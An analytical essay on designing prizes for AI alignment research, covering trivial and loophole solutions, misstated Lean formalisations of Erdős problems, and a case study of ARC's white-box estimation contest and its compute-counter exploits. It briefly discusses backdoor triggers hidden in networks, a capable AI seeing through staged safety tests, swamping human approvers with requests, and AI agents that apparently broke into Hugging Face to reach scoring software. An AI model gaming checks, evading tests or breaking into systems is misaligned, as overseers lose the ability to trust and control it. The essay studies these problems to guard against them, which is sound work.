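Researchers often defend distant problems, including work on idealised agents, by saying that they expose an obstacle every solution must overcome. If they are right, a sponsor can skip several links, because the problem doesn't have to resemble the deployed system as long as both involve the same obstacle. A proof that an approach can't work may also keep a developer from relying on it. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, argues that provable guarantees are suitable when a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure, such as from a capable system searching for its weaknesses.

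A sponsor can look for three kinds of evidence for such a claim. The first is a theorem that covers a whole family of methods, including some that developers plan to use. The second is experiments in which the obstacle appears without anyone deliberately adding it. The third is evidence that the obstacle remains when researchers change the details of the model.

The obfuscated-arguments problem does fairly well on these tests. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate and affects other proposals for overseeing capable systems, such as amplification. An older debate protocol avoids it by making the debaters write out the complete argument, but that gives up most of the efficiency that made debate attractive. Anyone who wants short debates about long arguments therefore has to deal with the problem.

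The scrambled circuits in the backdoor game match realistic threat models less closely. They rule out an efficient defence that works for all polynomial-size circuits, a very broad family. But the obstacle depends on an attacker who can write the function directly, and Kaneko's result shows that it disappears when the attacker controls only the labels in the training data. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although it might well produce models that are hard to read in a looser sense. Before calling the obstacle unavoidable, a sponsor would want to see a trained model whose triggers stay hidden from a defender with the full training record.

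ARC's 2026 contest on white-box estimation has a similar gap between problem and threat model, because it uses random networks and people are worried about trained ones.

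## Resistance to trivial solutions

Even very plausible linking assumptions don't help a sponsor if a trivial solution wins, because those assumptions depend on the winning submission containing the insight the sponsor wanted.

### How a submission can win and miss the intent

Sometimes nothing satisfies the hypotheses of the theorem a sponsor asks for. Snyder's four-row table showed that no agent can meet both of his requirements without circular preferences. Suppose a sponsor who didn't know this offered a prize for proving that every agent without circular preferences that meets both requirements accepts correction. The proof would take one line, because no such agent exists and so there is no counterexample. The same argument proves that every such agent resists correction.

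In other cases, a degenerate object satisfies the conclusion. Suppose a sponsor wants a safe warehouse robot and will pay for any agent π with H(π) ≤ 1%, where H is the chance that the robot injures someone in a year. V is the value of the robot's work. The figures are invented.

| Robot | H | V |
|---|---|---|
| Never leaves its charging dock | 0% | 0 |
| Moves slowly near people | 0.5% | 80 |
| Always moves at full speed | 5% | 100 |

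The robot in the dock wins. The sponsor can exclude it with a second condition:

V(π) ≥ 0.7 × V*,

where V* is the most that any robot can earn if it ignores safety, here 100. Only the slow robot now meets both conditions. But if three-quarters of the work is in aisles that people never enter, a robot that works there and stops everywhere else earns 75, and its designer has learned nothing about moving safely around people. The sponsor would have to apply the 70% requirement to the shared aisles separately. If it raised the requirement to 90%, none of these robots would qualify, and perhaps no robot could.

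A definition can also be weaker than the sponsor meant. Suppose the sponsor wants a protocol under which a person approves every risky action, and the statement counts an action as approved if the person doesn't object within ten seconds. A protocol that sends the person 500 requests at once will satisfy this definition, because nobody can read them all in ten seconds. The statement should have required a separate "yes" for each action.

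Brute force may be enough to win a prize if the problem is small. A sponsor who wants a method for finding backdoor triggers by studying a network's internals might offer a prize for finding one 40-bit trigger. There are about 1.1 trillion possible triggers of that length, and a computer that tests a billion a second could try them all in 18 minutes. For an 80-bit trigger, the same computer would need about 38 million years.

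Finally, entrants can exploit how success is measured. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere on a large collection of problems written in Lean, gives a small example. Suppose a problem asks what 1/2 × 2 equals and leaves a blank for the answer. Lean infers the type of number from the answer, so an entrant can fill in either the fraction 1, as intended, or the whole number 0. Lean's whole-number division drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0, the product is 0, and the checker accepts it. Fixing the answer's type in advance prevents this. Other exploits of this kind include the human simulator in ELK, which satisfies its training labels by predicting the labeller, and the ways around a compute limit that became an issue in ARC's white-box estimation contest.

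### Misstated problems in machine-checked mathematics

Lean checks a proof against the literal statement, so mathematicians who use it have much experience with trivial solutions. The best-known case is Erdős Problem 124. *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes how Alexeev gave several open problems to Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, one night in late 2025. By morning Aristotle had solved Problem 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections published in 1997.

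The problem is about sums of powers. Choose some bases d for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, such as 3, 4 and 7, where 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. List all the powers of each base in order, starting from 1:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct terms from this list. This follows from Brown's criterion, a known result that applies if the list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of all the earlier terms by more than 1. For any term x, the powers of a base d that are less than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, so the criterion holds.

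This completes the proof, which depends on the 1s at the start of the list. In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked a harder question, in which the powers start later and the list has no 1s. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the guaranteed sum then drops from x − 1 to x − 4 or lower, and the criterion no longer applies. Alexeev writes that this version still appears to be open.

In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Bloom accepted the proof as correct but judged the problem to be at the level of a mathematical competition. He noted that Aristotle had solved the easier of the two versions, and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it before. Terence Tao's explanation, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, was that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis when he restated the problem.

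A prize on the 1997 wording would have gone to Aristotle's operator within hours. Better proof-checking would not have prevented this, because the difficulty was in Erdős's own text. The Lean version also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the hard version and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation. He also took the easy argument's absence from the 1996 paper as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Erdős can no longer explain what he meant, but a sponsor can at least publish a plain account of what it wants alongside the formal statement, so that people testing the statement can compare the two.

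Most errors come from the translation into Lean. The version of Problem 480 in the DeepMind collection required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, which let Aristotle find a counterexample. In Problem 56, however, the conjecture itself lacked a hypothesis. Two mathematicians had disproved it in 1994 with a counterexample in which one parameter was 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise their work, Aristotle found a counterexample with parameters as small as 2.

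Leaving two words out of Erdős Problem 918 makes it trivial. The problem asks whether there is a certain infinite graph that needs a very large number of colours although all its subgraphs of a given smaller size need at most a countable infinity of them. One of Erdős's papers includes "at most", and another omits it. Without those words, no graph qualifies, because a subgraph can leave out every edge and then needs only one colour. AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover, found a trivial solution even when this second wording is restricted to subgraphs that keep every edge between their vertices.

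The collection has 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have corrected 291 mistakes of this sort. Translation caused 252 of them, unstated conventions in the original text 23, and errors in the original text 16. Human reviewers check every contribution, yet an audit of 100 statements from the first fixed release found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the intended claim. If these were prize problems, the sponsor might pay for a weaker result than intended on the last three, and entrants could not win the four that were impossible to prove.

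These figures are probably optimistic for alignment. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of conjectures about integer sequences, reports that these conjectures have a relatively low risk of mistranslation because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. The risk is greater when an object's definition depends on a long chain of other definitions, as the definition of an agent that accepts correction would.

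### Alignment problems as Lean propositions

In 2026 a participant in an online forum listed alignment's open problems, including corrigibility, value learning and deceptive alignment, and tried to reduce each to a proposition that is either true or false. He then wrote Lean code, with help from a language model, to show how the propositions depend on one another. He asked for feedback on the result and admitted that he had attempted too much in too little time.

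A reader looked at the code for debate and found much less than its names suggested. One theorem was supposed to show that a single error by the judge can certify a false claim. Its proof considered one specific example in which the judge is wrong and the verdict is therefore wrong. Another theorem, whose name referred to debate and to correcting the judge, appeared to be a simple inequality between integers. An invented theorem of the same type shows the problem. Define two numbers,

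debate_finds_truth = 3 and judge_can_be_corrected = 0,

and ask Lean to confirm that the first is greater than 0 and the second is not. Lean will do so, because 3 is greater than 0 and 0 isn't. The names look like a claim about oversight of AI systems, but Lean doesn't use their English meaning.

The author accepted most of this. He agreed that the second theorem's name was misleading and that a judge who can assess every basic claim doesn't need a debate. The reader also distrusted the frequent use of the keyword "axiom", which makes Lean accept a statement without proof. The author answered that most of the axioms were the propositions about open problems, which he had declared as hypotheses for others to check, and that the files on the debate game contained no axioms.

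That is a reasonable way to map a field, but if entrants for a prize could add their own axioms, they could assume the answer. The DeepMind collection accepts a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The naming problem needs a different check. Before launch, the sponsor can replace every name in the statement with a letter and ask an expert who hasn't seen the original what the statement means. If it means something trivial, such as "three is greater than zero", the sponsor has to rewrite it.

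### Prizes for proving alignment impossible

Another forum participant proposed a $10 million prize for a proof that nobody can guarantee the alignment of highly capable AI. He compared the proof to the Manhattan Project scientists' calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If alignment is impossible, he argued, a clear proof would give governments a much stronger case for regulation. If nobody finds a proof, the sponsor keeps the money, and the attempts may still produce useful ideas.

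Under many definitions of alignment, a very shallow result would win the prize, although the second half of this argument assumes that only a deep one could. Suppose, for example, that a program T could read any other program and decide correctly whether it ever does harm. Take any program P that only calculates, and write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P ever finishes. We could then find out whether P finishes by running T on the new program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P, so T is impossible.

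An entrant could submit that paragraph and claim $10 million. It has almost no bearing on whether a company can build a safe system, because the company needs to verify only its own system, not every possible program. As one reader pointed out, programmers routinely prove that particular programs finish.

The proposer agreed that a proof that alignment *is* possible should win as well. This opens the prize to the robot in the dock.

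| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No program can decide, for every program, whether it is harmless | True, by the argument above |
| No program is provably harmless | False, since a program that does nothing is provably harmless |
| No AI system can both match human experts at a given list of tasks and be provably harmless | Unknown, and someone must first define "match" and "harmless" |

Only the last claim is worth $10 million, and it needs the definitions that the field doesn't have. The proposer later asked a more exact question, which was whether some procedure, given full access to an AI system's design, parameters and training history, can extract the complete criteria by which the system will choose its actions for every possible input. As worded, this question also has a trivial answer. The parameters and the program that runs them already are the complete criteria, so a procedure that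 copies them succeeds. The sponsor presumably wants criteria that a person can understand, which are much harder to define.

A narrow theorem would also not have the political effect the proposer wanted. He imagined a senator confronting the head of an AI company with the proof. A reader predicted that the executive would say the assumptions didn't apply to the company's system, which would be true for a proof like the one above.

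### Defences

A sponsor can require a non-trivial example. Anyone claiming a theorem about all agents that accept correction, for instance, would have to present at least one that also does a stated amount of useful work. This rules out proofs about agents that don't exist, and it excludes a robot that just stays in its dock if the required amount of work is high enough.

The sponsor should test its own definitions in the same way, with one object that ought to qualify and one that ought not to. In an early definition in the DeepMind collection, a polynomial had odd coefficients if *every* coefficient was odd. Lean gives a polynomial infinitely many coefficients, which are all zero above its highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and a test on x + 1 would have exposed the mistake. More than a third of the statements in the collection are now tests or basic facts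 that support its definitions. The sponsor can't always test with a qualifying object, because some prizes are for finding one and the sponsor doesn't know whether any exists.

For problems with a score, the sponsor can set a baseline by running trivial methods itself, such as doing nothing, guessing at random and searching exhaustively with the full computing budget, and then setting the winning score well above the best result. This would have caught the 40-bit trigger. But the sponsor has to think of these methods before the entrants do, and raising the baseline after launch is an amendment like any other.

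Paying people to find trivial solutions before launch can catch methods that the sponsor didn't think of. The bounty has to be large, though, because someone who finds a flaw could wait and use it to win the prize. AI provers avoid this problem and make part of the search less expensive. *Formal Conjectures* reports that AlphaProof regularly attempts to prove and disprove statements across the collection, and that successful attempts mostly reveal mistakes in the statements. A sponsor can run a prover on its statement, on the negation, and on versions with one hypothesis removed. If the prover succeeds without a hypothesis that was supposed to make the problem hard, something is wrong with the statement.

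An AI system's failure to solve a problem is less informative. In modest runs, three AI systems solved none of 100 open problems from the collection, but the maintainers have since reclassified 17 of them as solved. Three of those already had published solutions that the people who wrote the Lean versions had missed.

Hidden tests prevent entrants from fitting a submission to the examples used to judge it, which is why the image problem uses 10,000 secret photographs. But if entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores, they can work out the hidden answers by changing their answer for one photograph at a time and checking whether the score changes. The sponsor can keep a second hidden set and use it only once, for the final decision. It should also keep the scoring software out of reach, given what the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been looking for. Hidden tests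 can't be used for a prize that asks for a proof, since entrants have to see the statement they are proving.

None of these defences is complete, so sponsors may want a final clause that lets judges refuse a solution that goes against the spirit of the problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, which uses an external force, is an example of the kind of case judges would have to decide. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (September 2026) that three other mathematicians had proved the method cannot work without a highly contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that "the Clay problem is settled", but that the main problem was still open.

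Other experts disagreed. Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach behind the solution, said that every known fluid is under some external force, so including one makes complete sense. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". With a spirit clause, whether the $1 million was awarded could depend on which of these mathematicians sat on the panel. The solution also built on years of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so the judges could not have dismissed it as an easy trick.

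The clause therefore gives up the neutrality that the formal statement was meant to secure. Entrants can check their work against the published text before submitting, but not against the judges' later view of its purpose. By then the judges also know who has won and how, and the sponsor keeps the prize money if they refuse to award it. The clause matters only when people disagree about whether a solution is good, and the prize then becomes a judged contest, although its entrants thought they had an exact winning condition.

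A much narrower clause avoids most of this. The sponsor can reserve the right to refuse submissions that exploit a fault in the checking software, such as a bug that makes Lean accept a false statement. These submissions don't meet the formal statement, which requires a proof, and an outside expert can confirm the fault without judging what the sponsor intended. If a valid proof wins through a loophole in the mathematics, the sponsor should pay. A sponsor that wants some discretion even then can promise in advance to give any refused prize money to an unrelated charity, so that it never saves money by refusing a winner.

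## The four criteria in one contest: ARC's white-box estimation challenge

ARC kept its judges' discretion separate from the formal problem statement in its 2026 contest on white-box estimation. It awards most of the money according to programs' scores, and a smaller prize to the method its researchers find most instructive. "White-box" means that entrants may use a network's internal numbers as well as its outputs. ARC runs the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. A warm-up round opened at the end of May, followed by two phases with a combined $150,000 in prizes.

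### The task and the score

Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a neural network and estimates the network's average output. AIcrowd defines the network layer by layer:

h⁽⁰⁾ = X, and h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for l = 1, …, L.

The input X is a list of n random numbers from the standard normal distribution, where n is the network's width. Each of the L hidden layers multiplies the previous layer's n values by a weight matrix W, and ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The weights are also random, with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the network is untrained. The program must estimate E[h⁽ᴸ⁾(X)], the average of each of the n final values over all possible inputs.

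These averages have no exact formula. AIcrowd therefore runs each network on about 15,000 times as many random inputs as an entrant could afford, and treats the results as the truth. The score for one network is

s = MSE × max(0.1, C/B),

where MSE is the mean squared error over the n final values, C is the computing that the program used and B is the budget. Both are counts of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. The overall score is the average over many networks, and lower is better.

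The obvious method is sampling: running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results. Its mean squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of a single run. In the first phase, one run took about 4.2 million FLOPs and the budget was 272 billion, enough for about 65,000 runs. An entrant who used half the budget would double the error and halve the multiplier, leaving the score unchanged. The same is true of any amount of compute above the 10% floor, so entrants can only improve on plain sampling with a better method. In *predicting a network without running*, an account for general readers, the entrant jamesrahenry describes this as a search for places where mathematics can substitute for computing power.

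### Estimating without running the network

The contest grew out of *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), a paper by ARC's researchers on the same kind of network, known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP. Their approach, which they call mechanistic estimation, uses the weights to work out how the network transforms the whole distribution of inputs, without running the network on any samples.

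Their method, cumulant propagation, summarises each layer's values by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The algorithm starts with the input's cumulants and updates them at every layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple, exact way, but applying ReLU does not, so the algorithm approximates ReLU's effect with a series and ignores cumulants above some order K.

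A tiny network shows what each order contributes. It has a single input x and a first layer with two values, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The second layer computes a = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and b = ReLU(h₁ + h₂). The table gives the averages a method would estimate if it treated h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂ as normally distributed.

| What the method tracks | Estimate for a | Estimate for b |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.329 | 0.871 |
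| Means, variances and covariances | 0.399 | 0.824 |
| True average | 0.399 | 0.798 |

The first method doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. Including their covariance fully corrects the estimate for a. The estimate for b stays too high because it replaces h₁ + h₂, which equals |x| and is never negative, with a normal variable of the same mean and variance. That variable is sometimes negative, and ReLU raises its average by turning the negative values into zeros. Third-order cumulants measure the kind of lopsidedness that |x| has.

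They also take a lot of memory and computation, since a layer of width 256 has 256³ of them, or about 17 million (fewer after allowing for symmetry). Wu and colleagues store them in a compressed, "factorised" form, which makes the algorithm about n times faster.

The method works better on wide networks, because each input to a ReLU is a sum of many small contributions and is therefore nearly normal. Wu and colleagues proved that the mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ for networks of fixed depth with polynomial functions in place of ReLU. For a small enough target error ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the factorised algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε².

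The method works less well in deeper networks, because each layer's approximation errors pass into the next. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, the factorised versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ.

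### From average outputs to catastrophic ones

Estimating the average output of a random network is far removed from any threat model. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) connects the two through a simple training scheme. A detector labels each output of an AI model as catastrophic or not. The developers search for inputs that tend to produce catastrophic outputs while training the model to avoid producing them. But if a catastrophe is rare enough, it may never occur among the samples, in which case training won't teach the model to avoid it. A mechanistic estimate could still assign the event a probability, which training could reduce.

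Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* adds that a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by staged tests, no matter how many its developers run.

This plan is based on a conjecture that Neyman and colleagues call the matching sampling principle. In Wu and colleagues' version, a mechanistic method can match or beat any estimation procedure if it is given the training history or whatever other process selected the network's weights. The conjecture implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategy, without having them play. When asked what ARC's research bet rested on, Hilton cited examples where the principle seems to hold, the lack of compelling counterexamples, and more abstract philosophical reasoning.

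In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights. He expects the inductive step to be much harder.

### Why the networks are random

Several readers of the announcement wanted the contest to use trained networks instead. One, who had already submitted an entry, said this would be much more motivating.

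Christiano replied that trained networks contain all the mess of random ones, with much richer structure on top. He thought current algorithms handled even the random part too poorly to allow a convincing analysis of a trained network, except where very long training had reduced the network to something simple. He thought good algorithms for random networks probably exist, and nobody has found them because so few people have looked. If they don't exist, ARC would rather find out soon and give up the project. He also compared the problem to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks and often stops where "a bunch of messy and complicated stuff happens" and researchers can't tell whether the mess matters.

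This claim about an unavoidable obstacle is fairly strong, since every trained network starts out random. But another commenter doubted that the unexplained part of a trained network would look like random noise. He expected it to have its own structure, and asked whether a normal distribution with a few higher cumulants could describe it. If he is right, a perfect method for random networks might be of limited use for trained ones.

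Hilton gave a different reason, which concerns the contest more than the research. To run a contest on trained networks, the organisers would have to specify how they trained them. Entrants could then train thousands of networks the same way and use a lot of computing in advance to fit a predictor from weights to average outputs. Mechanistic methods would have trouble beating this predictor, even though it would explain nothing. One reader said he had already built something similar, a model that extracts memorised strings from a small trained network faster than sampling does.

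A predictor has much less to learn from when the weights are random. In the first phase, someone trained a predictor on 499,000 random networks, and it scored about three times worse than plain sampling. Learned components did better when used to correct other estimates.

Randomness therefore makes the problem more tractable and harder to win trivially, but further from the threat model. Even if ARC manages the inductive step, it still needs to extend its methods from inputs with a known formula to real data, and from small MLPs to the much larger systems that companies deploy. Wu and colleagues took a small step towards training by using their estimates to teach one small network to imitate another. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees cover only random networks.

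ARC could have shortened the chain by scoring estimates of rare events, which are what the safety argument is about. The contest instead scores estimates of averages, which sampling handles well. In the paper's test on rare events, the mechanistic method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples. That many samples would include such an event about one time in a hundred.

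A contest could have entrants estimate the probability that a final value exceeds some high threshold. The organisers' reference runs use about a billion inputs per network, enough to measure the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within about 3%. An entrant with 65,000 samples would see no such event 94% of the time. The score would have to use relative error, because guessing zero gives a tiny squared error. Some sampling methods target rare events, so a mechanistic method wouldn't be guaranteed to win, but the contest would at least reward the ability that ARC says it needs.

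### Gaps in the compute counter

The score depends on how much computation an entry uses, so the adjudicator has to measure it. AIcrowd wrote a numerical library, flopscope, that counts the operations an entrant's program performs. In the first phase, programs could also compute outside the library, and AIcrowd converted the running time into FLOPs at a fixed rate. ARC warned from the start that the counter could be hacked.

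By late July, entrants had found three kinds of gap, which AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) describes along with the repairs:

- **Number precision.** The counter charged the same for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones, so entrants could pack two small numbers into a large one and get two results for the price of one. AIcrowd doubled the price of 64-bit arithmetic.
- **Data movement.** Copying and looking up values cost nothing, so entrants could compute a large table in advance and look results up for free. AIcrowd began to charge for these operations.
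- **Processor time.** The conversion rate for outside computing assumed one processor core, but programs had access to many. Some entrants ran ordinary sampling on all of them and paid for one. AIcrowd cut the access to a single core.

AIcrowd says many submissions exploited the first two gaps. When it checked a random selection for the third, the vast majority were clean.

The last repair only partly worked, because AIcrowd counted each second of outside computing as 100 billion operations, while one participant calculated that a single core does 150 to 200 billion a second on this kind of work. By that estimate, up to half of the outside operations still went uncounted. For the second phase, AIcrowd banned outside computing and allowed programs only 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. Another entrant found that the counter missed the additions in certain large operations, which roughly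 doubled the effective budget. They reported the error and did not put forward the entry that had used it.

An entrant who exploits such a gap can win with plain sampling and extra computing, without teaching ARC anything about networks. A prize for a proof doesn't have this weakness, because the length of the proof doesn't affect who wins. Any contest on efficiency has to set how much computing each operation counts as, and each error could allow a trivial solution.

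AIcrowd gave contestants more reason to report gaps than the prize amounts suggest. Reports counted towards community prizes of $500 to $5,000, far less than the $25,000 for first place. But AIcrowd reserved the right to correct the prices during the final evaluation and rerun the affected entries, so an exploit kept secret could become worthless. It also promised not to disqualify anyone merely for finding an exploit.

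Some entrants took a different shortcut and tuned their programs to the 50 public test networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner noticed an entry that used the same amount of compute on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. AIcrowd allowed such tuning but based the prizes on new, secret networks, so it gave no advantage.

In August AIcrowd rescored the public leaderboard, and the two leading entries disappeared from it. Their errors had been too small to explain with any published method. The public record of the removal contains no description of how either entry worked.

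### What won when the networks got deeper

In the warm-up round, with eight hidden layers, the best entries appeared to be variants of ARC's own third-order method combined with learned components. ARC raised the depth to 32 layers for the first phase and expected this to favour new mechanistic ideas, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

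*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is the most detailed account of these methods. A participant compiled it from other participants' write-ups with a language model's help. Its figures are mostly the entrants' own, and the scores come from the public test networks, so they may differ from the final scores. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) gives the figures for one entry directly.

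| First-phase method | Score, in billionths |
|---|---|
| Two leading entries, later removed | 0.095 and 1.5 |
| Leading entry after the removals, method unpublished | 18 |
| Fixed sampling design with a mechanistic correction | 91 |
| Fixed sampling design (skye_nygaard) | 155 |
| Plain sampling | 647 |
| Mechanistic estimator | 1,653 |
| Predictor trained on 499,000 networks | 1,950 |

A fixed sampling design replaces random inputs with one carefully chosen list used for every network. The most popular list had 66,048 directions, made up of 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions and their opposites. It covers the space more evenly than random points do. According to jamesrahenry, four teams built it independently. One team proved that, for an idealised network of infinite width and 32 layers, no fixed list of that size with non-negative weights can beat it by more than about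 0.02%.

That is a real mathematical result, but it concerns where to place samples and explains almost nothing about how a particular network's weights produce its outputs. ARC had allowed any method because it ultimately wanted whichever performed best, though it strongly expected the best method to avoid sampling altogether. In the first phase, the work rewarded under the formal statement met ARC's criteria but wasn't what ARC had hoped to see.

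The mechanistic estimator in the table shows how far apart the two were. The team that built it, which also built the corrected design in the table, used a technique from cosmology to compress the fourth-order cumulants. On 30 test networks with 32 layers, the estimator's error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method, with about 1/200 of the fourth-order method's compute. This may be the sort of advance ARC wanted most. Yet the estimator's error was 7.94 times that of the fixed sampling design on the same networks, and its score was two and a half times worse than plain sampling's.

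The same team's mechanistic ideas did help when combined with sampling. Using a mechanistic estimate at the ninth layer to correct the samples reduced the final error by about 18% (95% confidence interval 8% to 26%).

Another participant tested what mechanistic methods could achieve in principle by giving an estimator true values that no entrant could have known. At this network depth, an estimator with the exact means and covariances at every layer would have scored about 55 billionths, three times worse than the surviving leader. Adding the exact third- and fourth-order cumulants for each neuron would have improved the score to about 8 billionths, enough to beat that leader, but no one knew how to compute this higher-order information within the budget.

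The contest results are some evidence against ARC's bet. Many teams worked on the problem for weeks, most of them with AI help, and no published mechanistic method performed nearly as well as the sampling designs at 32 layers. But the matching sampling principle is only that a good mechanistic method exists, and the teams' failure to find one can't refute that. ARC didn't state beforehand how much failure would change its mind, which a sponsor has to do if it wants a prize to test such a claim.

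The contest was designed to be tractable in one sense, because it has no pass mark and somebody wins each score prize however small the advance. ARC knew that its own methods broke down with depth and was confident that people could improve them. It also wanted to see how far language models could get on a problem with a clear metric. They seem to have got quite far, but in similar directions. One entrant reported using billions of tokens and editing no code by hand. This entrant suspected that the teams had converged on the same constructions because they were asking the same models, which would mean that the prize paid for some of the same work several times.

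### What changed between rounds

ARC and AIcrowd changed the problem at each stage. The first-phase terms come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and the later updates. The rows on network runs and on (L/n)³ are calculated from the other figures.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width, n | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers, L | 8 | 32 | 16 |
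| Budget per network, in FLOPs | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Network runs the budget buys | about 65,000 | about 65,000 | about 65,500 |
| (L/n)³ | 1/32,768 | 1/512 | 1/262,144 |
| Computing outside the counter | Charged by time | Charged by time | Prohibited |
| Closing date | Mid-June | 31 July, then 10 August | 19 September, then 17 October |
| Deadline for write-ups | None | 7 August, then 17 August | 26 September, then 24 October |

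The budget allows sampling almost the same number of network runs in every round, but the prospects of cumulant propagation have changed a lot. If the conjectured error bound is right, the bound for a third-order method was 64 times larger in the first phase than in the warm-up, and is 512 times smaller in the second phase than in the first.

The results have followed this pattern. 504aldo reports in *Everything we tried* that a third-order cumulant method was in about tenth place in the second phase while using a quarter of the budget. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes another second-phase entry, which combines 75% of an analytic estimate with 25% of a sampled one. Neither write-up shows which entry was leading.

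The formal statement is thus unstable under variation, because whether mechanistic methods beat sampling depends on the width and depth the organisers choose. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at 35 combinations of width and depth, with the same compute for each method. Sampling overtook the analytic method somewhere below 24 layers at width 64, but not until 48 layers or more at width 1,024. ARC had set the first phase almost exactly at the crossover, where the two methods were about level, with an error ratio of 1.04 and a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.38.

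ARC would have learned more by scoring each entry on several widths and depths. The results would then show how each method's error scales, which is the subject of the theorems and matters for the far larger networks in use. The evaluation would take more computation, but the contest would be harder to win by tuning a program to one setting.

AIcrowd says it made the second-phase networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This was fair to entrants, because the organisers announced the change when the phase opened and it applied to everyone. But it limits what a win for a mechanistic method in that phase would prove.

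The changes during the first phase were more awkward. While the prize was open, AIcrowd changed how much computing it counted for operations, and it regraded every affected entry under the new count. Judging each entry by the rules in force when it was submitted works for a prize with an exact winning condition, but this contest had to rank scores, and scores based on different counts can't be compared. The regrading was consistent, but an honest entrant who had used 64-bit numbers out of habit saw their computing total roughly double near the end.

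The published texts also contradicted each other. According to one guide, only accuracy counted, but according to another, unused budget improved the score. An entrant pointed out that entrants would write different programs depending on which guide they followed, and an organiser agreed that the first was wrong or at least confusing. AIcrowd's main contest page gives the floor in the score formula as 0.5, while its first-phase update gives 0.1 and says this hasn't changed. A contest decided by a formula should at minimum publish a single authoritative copy of it.

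The organisers were right to hold a warm-up round without prizes, which they used to find faults before money was at stake. The round was too short to reveal the gaps in the counter, perhaps because people search harder when there are prizes.

### The prize for ideas

A fifth of the prize money in each phase goes to a separate prize for algorithmic ideas, worth $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) says ARC will award it, at its discretion, to the method that most improves understanding of white-box estimation for random networks. ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods, and less in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code from a language model. Entrants may use language models freely but must disclose how much the models contributed and label unchecked explanations as guesses.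 ARC may skip submissions that make dubious claims without such a warning.

This protects the sponsor's intent much better than a clause that lets judges reject a winning score. ARC can reward a mechanistic idea from the middle of the leaderboard and still pay the entrant with the best sampler, so nobody has to argue about whether sampling was in the spirit of the contest.

The prize also seems to have produced most of what outsiders can learn from the first phase. Its deadline fell a week after submissions closed, so entrants could explain their methods without helping their rivals. By 18 August the forum's write-up section had 67 topics, including the tests with exact cumulants and long lists of failed ideas with measurements. At least one late entry combined parts that other teams had published. In the second phase, 504aldo decided the top places were out of reach and published the complete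 method, along with 25 failed ideas, before the phase ended.

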